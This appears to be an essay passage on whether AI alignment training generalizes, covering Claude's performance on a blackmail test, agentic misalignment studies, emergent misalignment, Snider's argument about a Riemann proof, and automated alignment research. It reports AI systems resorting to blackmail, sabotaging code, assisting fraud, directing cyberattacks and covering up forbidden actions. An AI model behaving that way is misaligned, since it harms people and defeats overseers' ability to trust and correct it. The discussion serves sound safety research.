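Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will face, so they depend on its good behavior carrying over to new situations. If a model could only imitate, it would be safe only in situations its examples covered. The advice experiment shows that good behavior can carry over between very different situations, from advising a person to resisting temptation as an agent.

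Alignment training often does not generalize to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Direct training on a test can therefore hide a problem by removing the symptom that researchers measure. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

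New failures have also continued to appear. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud when they acted as agents. Careful training in good conduct may not change a model's behavior broadly, even though emergent misalignment shows that a few thousand bad examples can. The 200 examples that reversed emergent misalignment offer only limited reassurance, because they restored a character that earlier training had already built.

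### The argument over mathematical progress

The Riemann proof started a dispute about whether capabilities are now outrunning alignment. Pessimists start from Yudkowsky's point that such models will also speed up AI research, and conclude that current alignment methods will probably fail on the resulting systems. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, a reply to Gowers, Yudkowsky and others, Snider (2026) agrees that the models will speed up AI research but rejects the pessimists' conclusion.

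Snider argues that models became superhuman researchers before they could act independently in the wider world, which he calls "a lucky ordering for safety". Some researchers feared a "sharp left turn", in which capabilities generalize to new situations but alignment does not. He says this has not happened, and cites as evidence that people can leave Claude to work on a computer for weeks. The same persistence that produced a proof might therefore help to solve alignment.

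One successful project is limited evidence of good conduct, especially since Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Good behaviour now also doesn't resolve the main worry, which is about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but expressed great concern about later ones.

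Snider's hope that AI could do alignment research has some experimental support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods still worked on larger models and in a separate test of long conversations.

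These problems all had public tests that could score each attempt. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from tasks that are hard to supervise, where people may not notice an AI researcher's mistakes. One such task is finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. No program can reject a false claim that a model is safe the way Lean can reject a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One reader replied to Snider that the proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but not if lasting alignment is far harder or does not exist.
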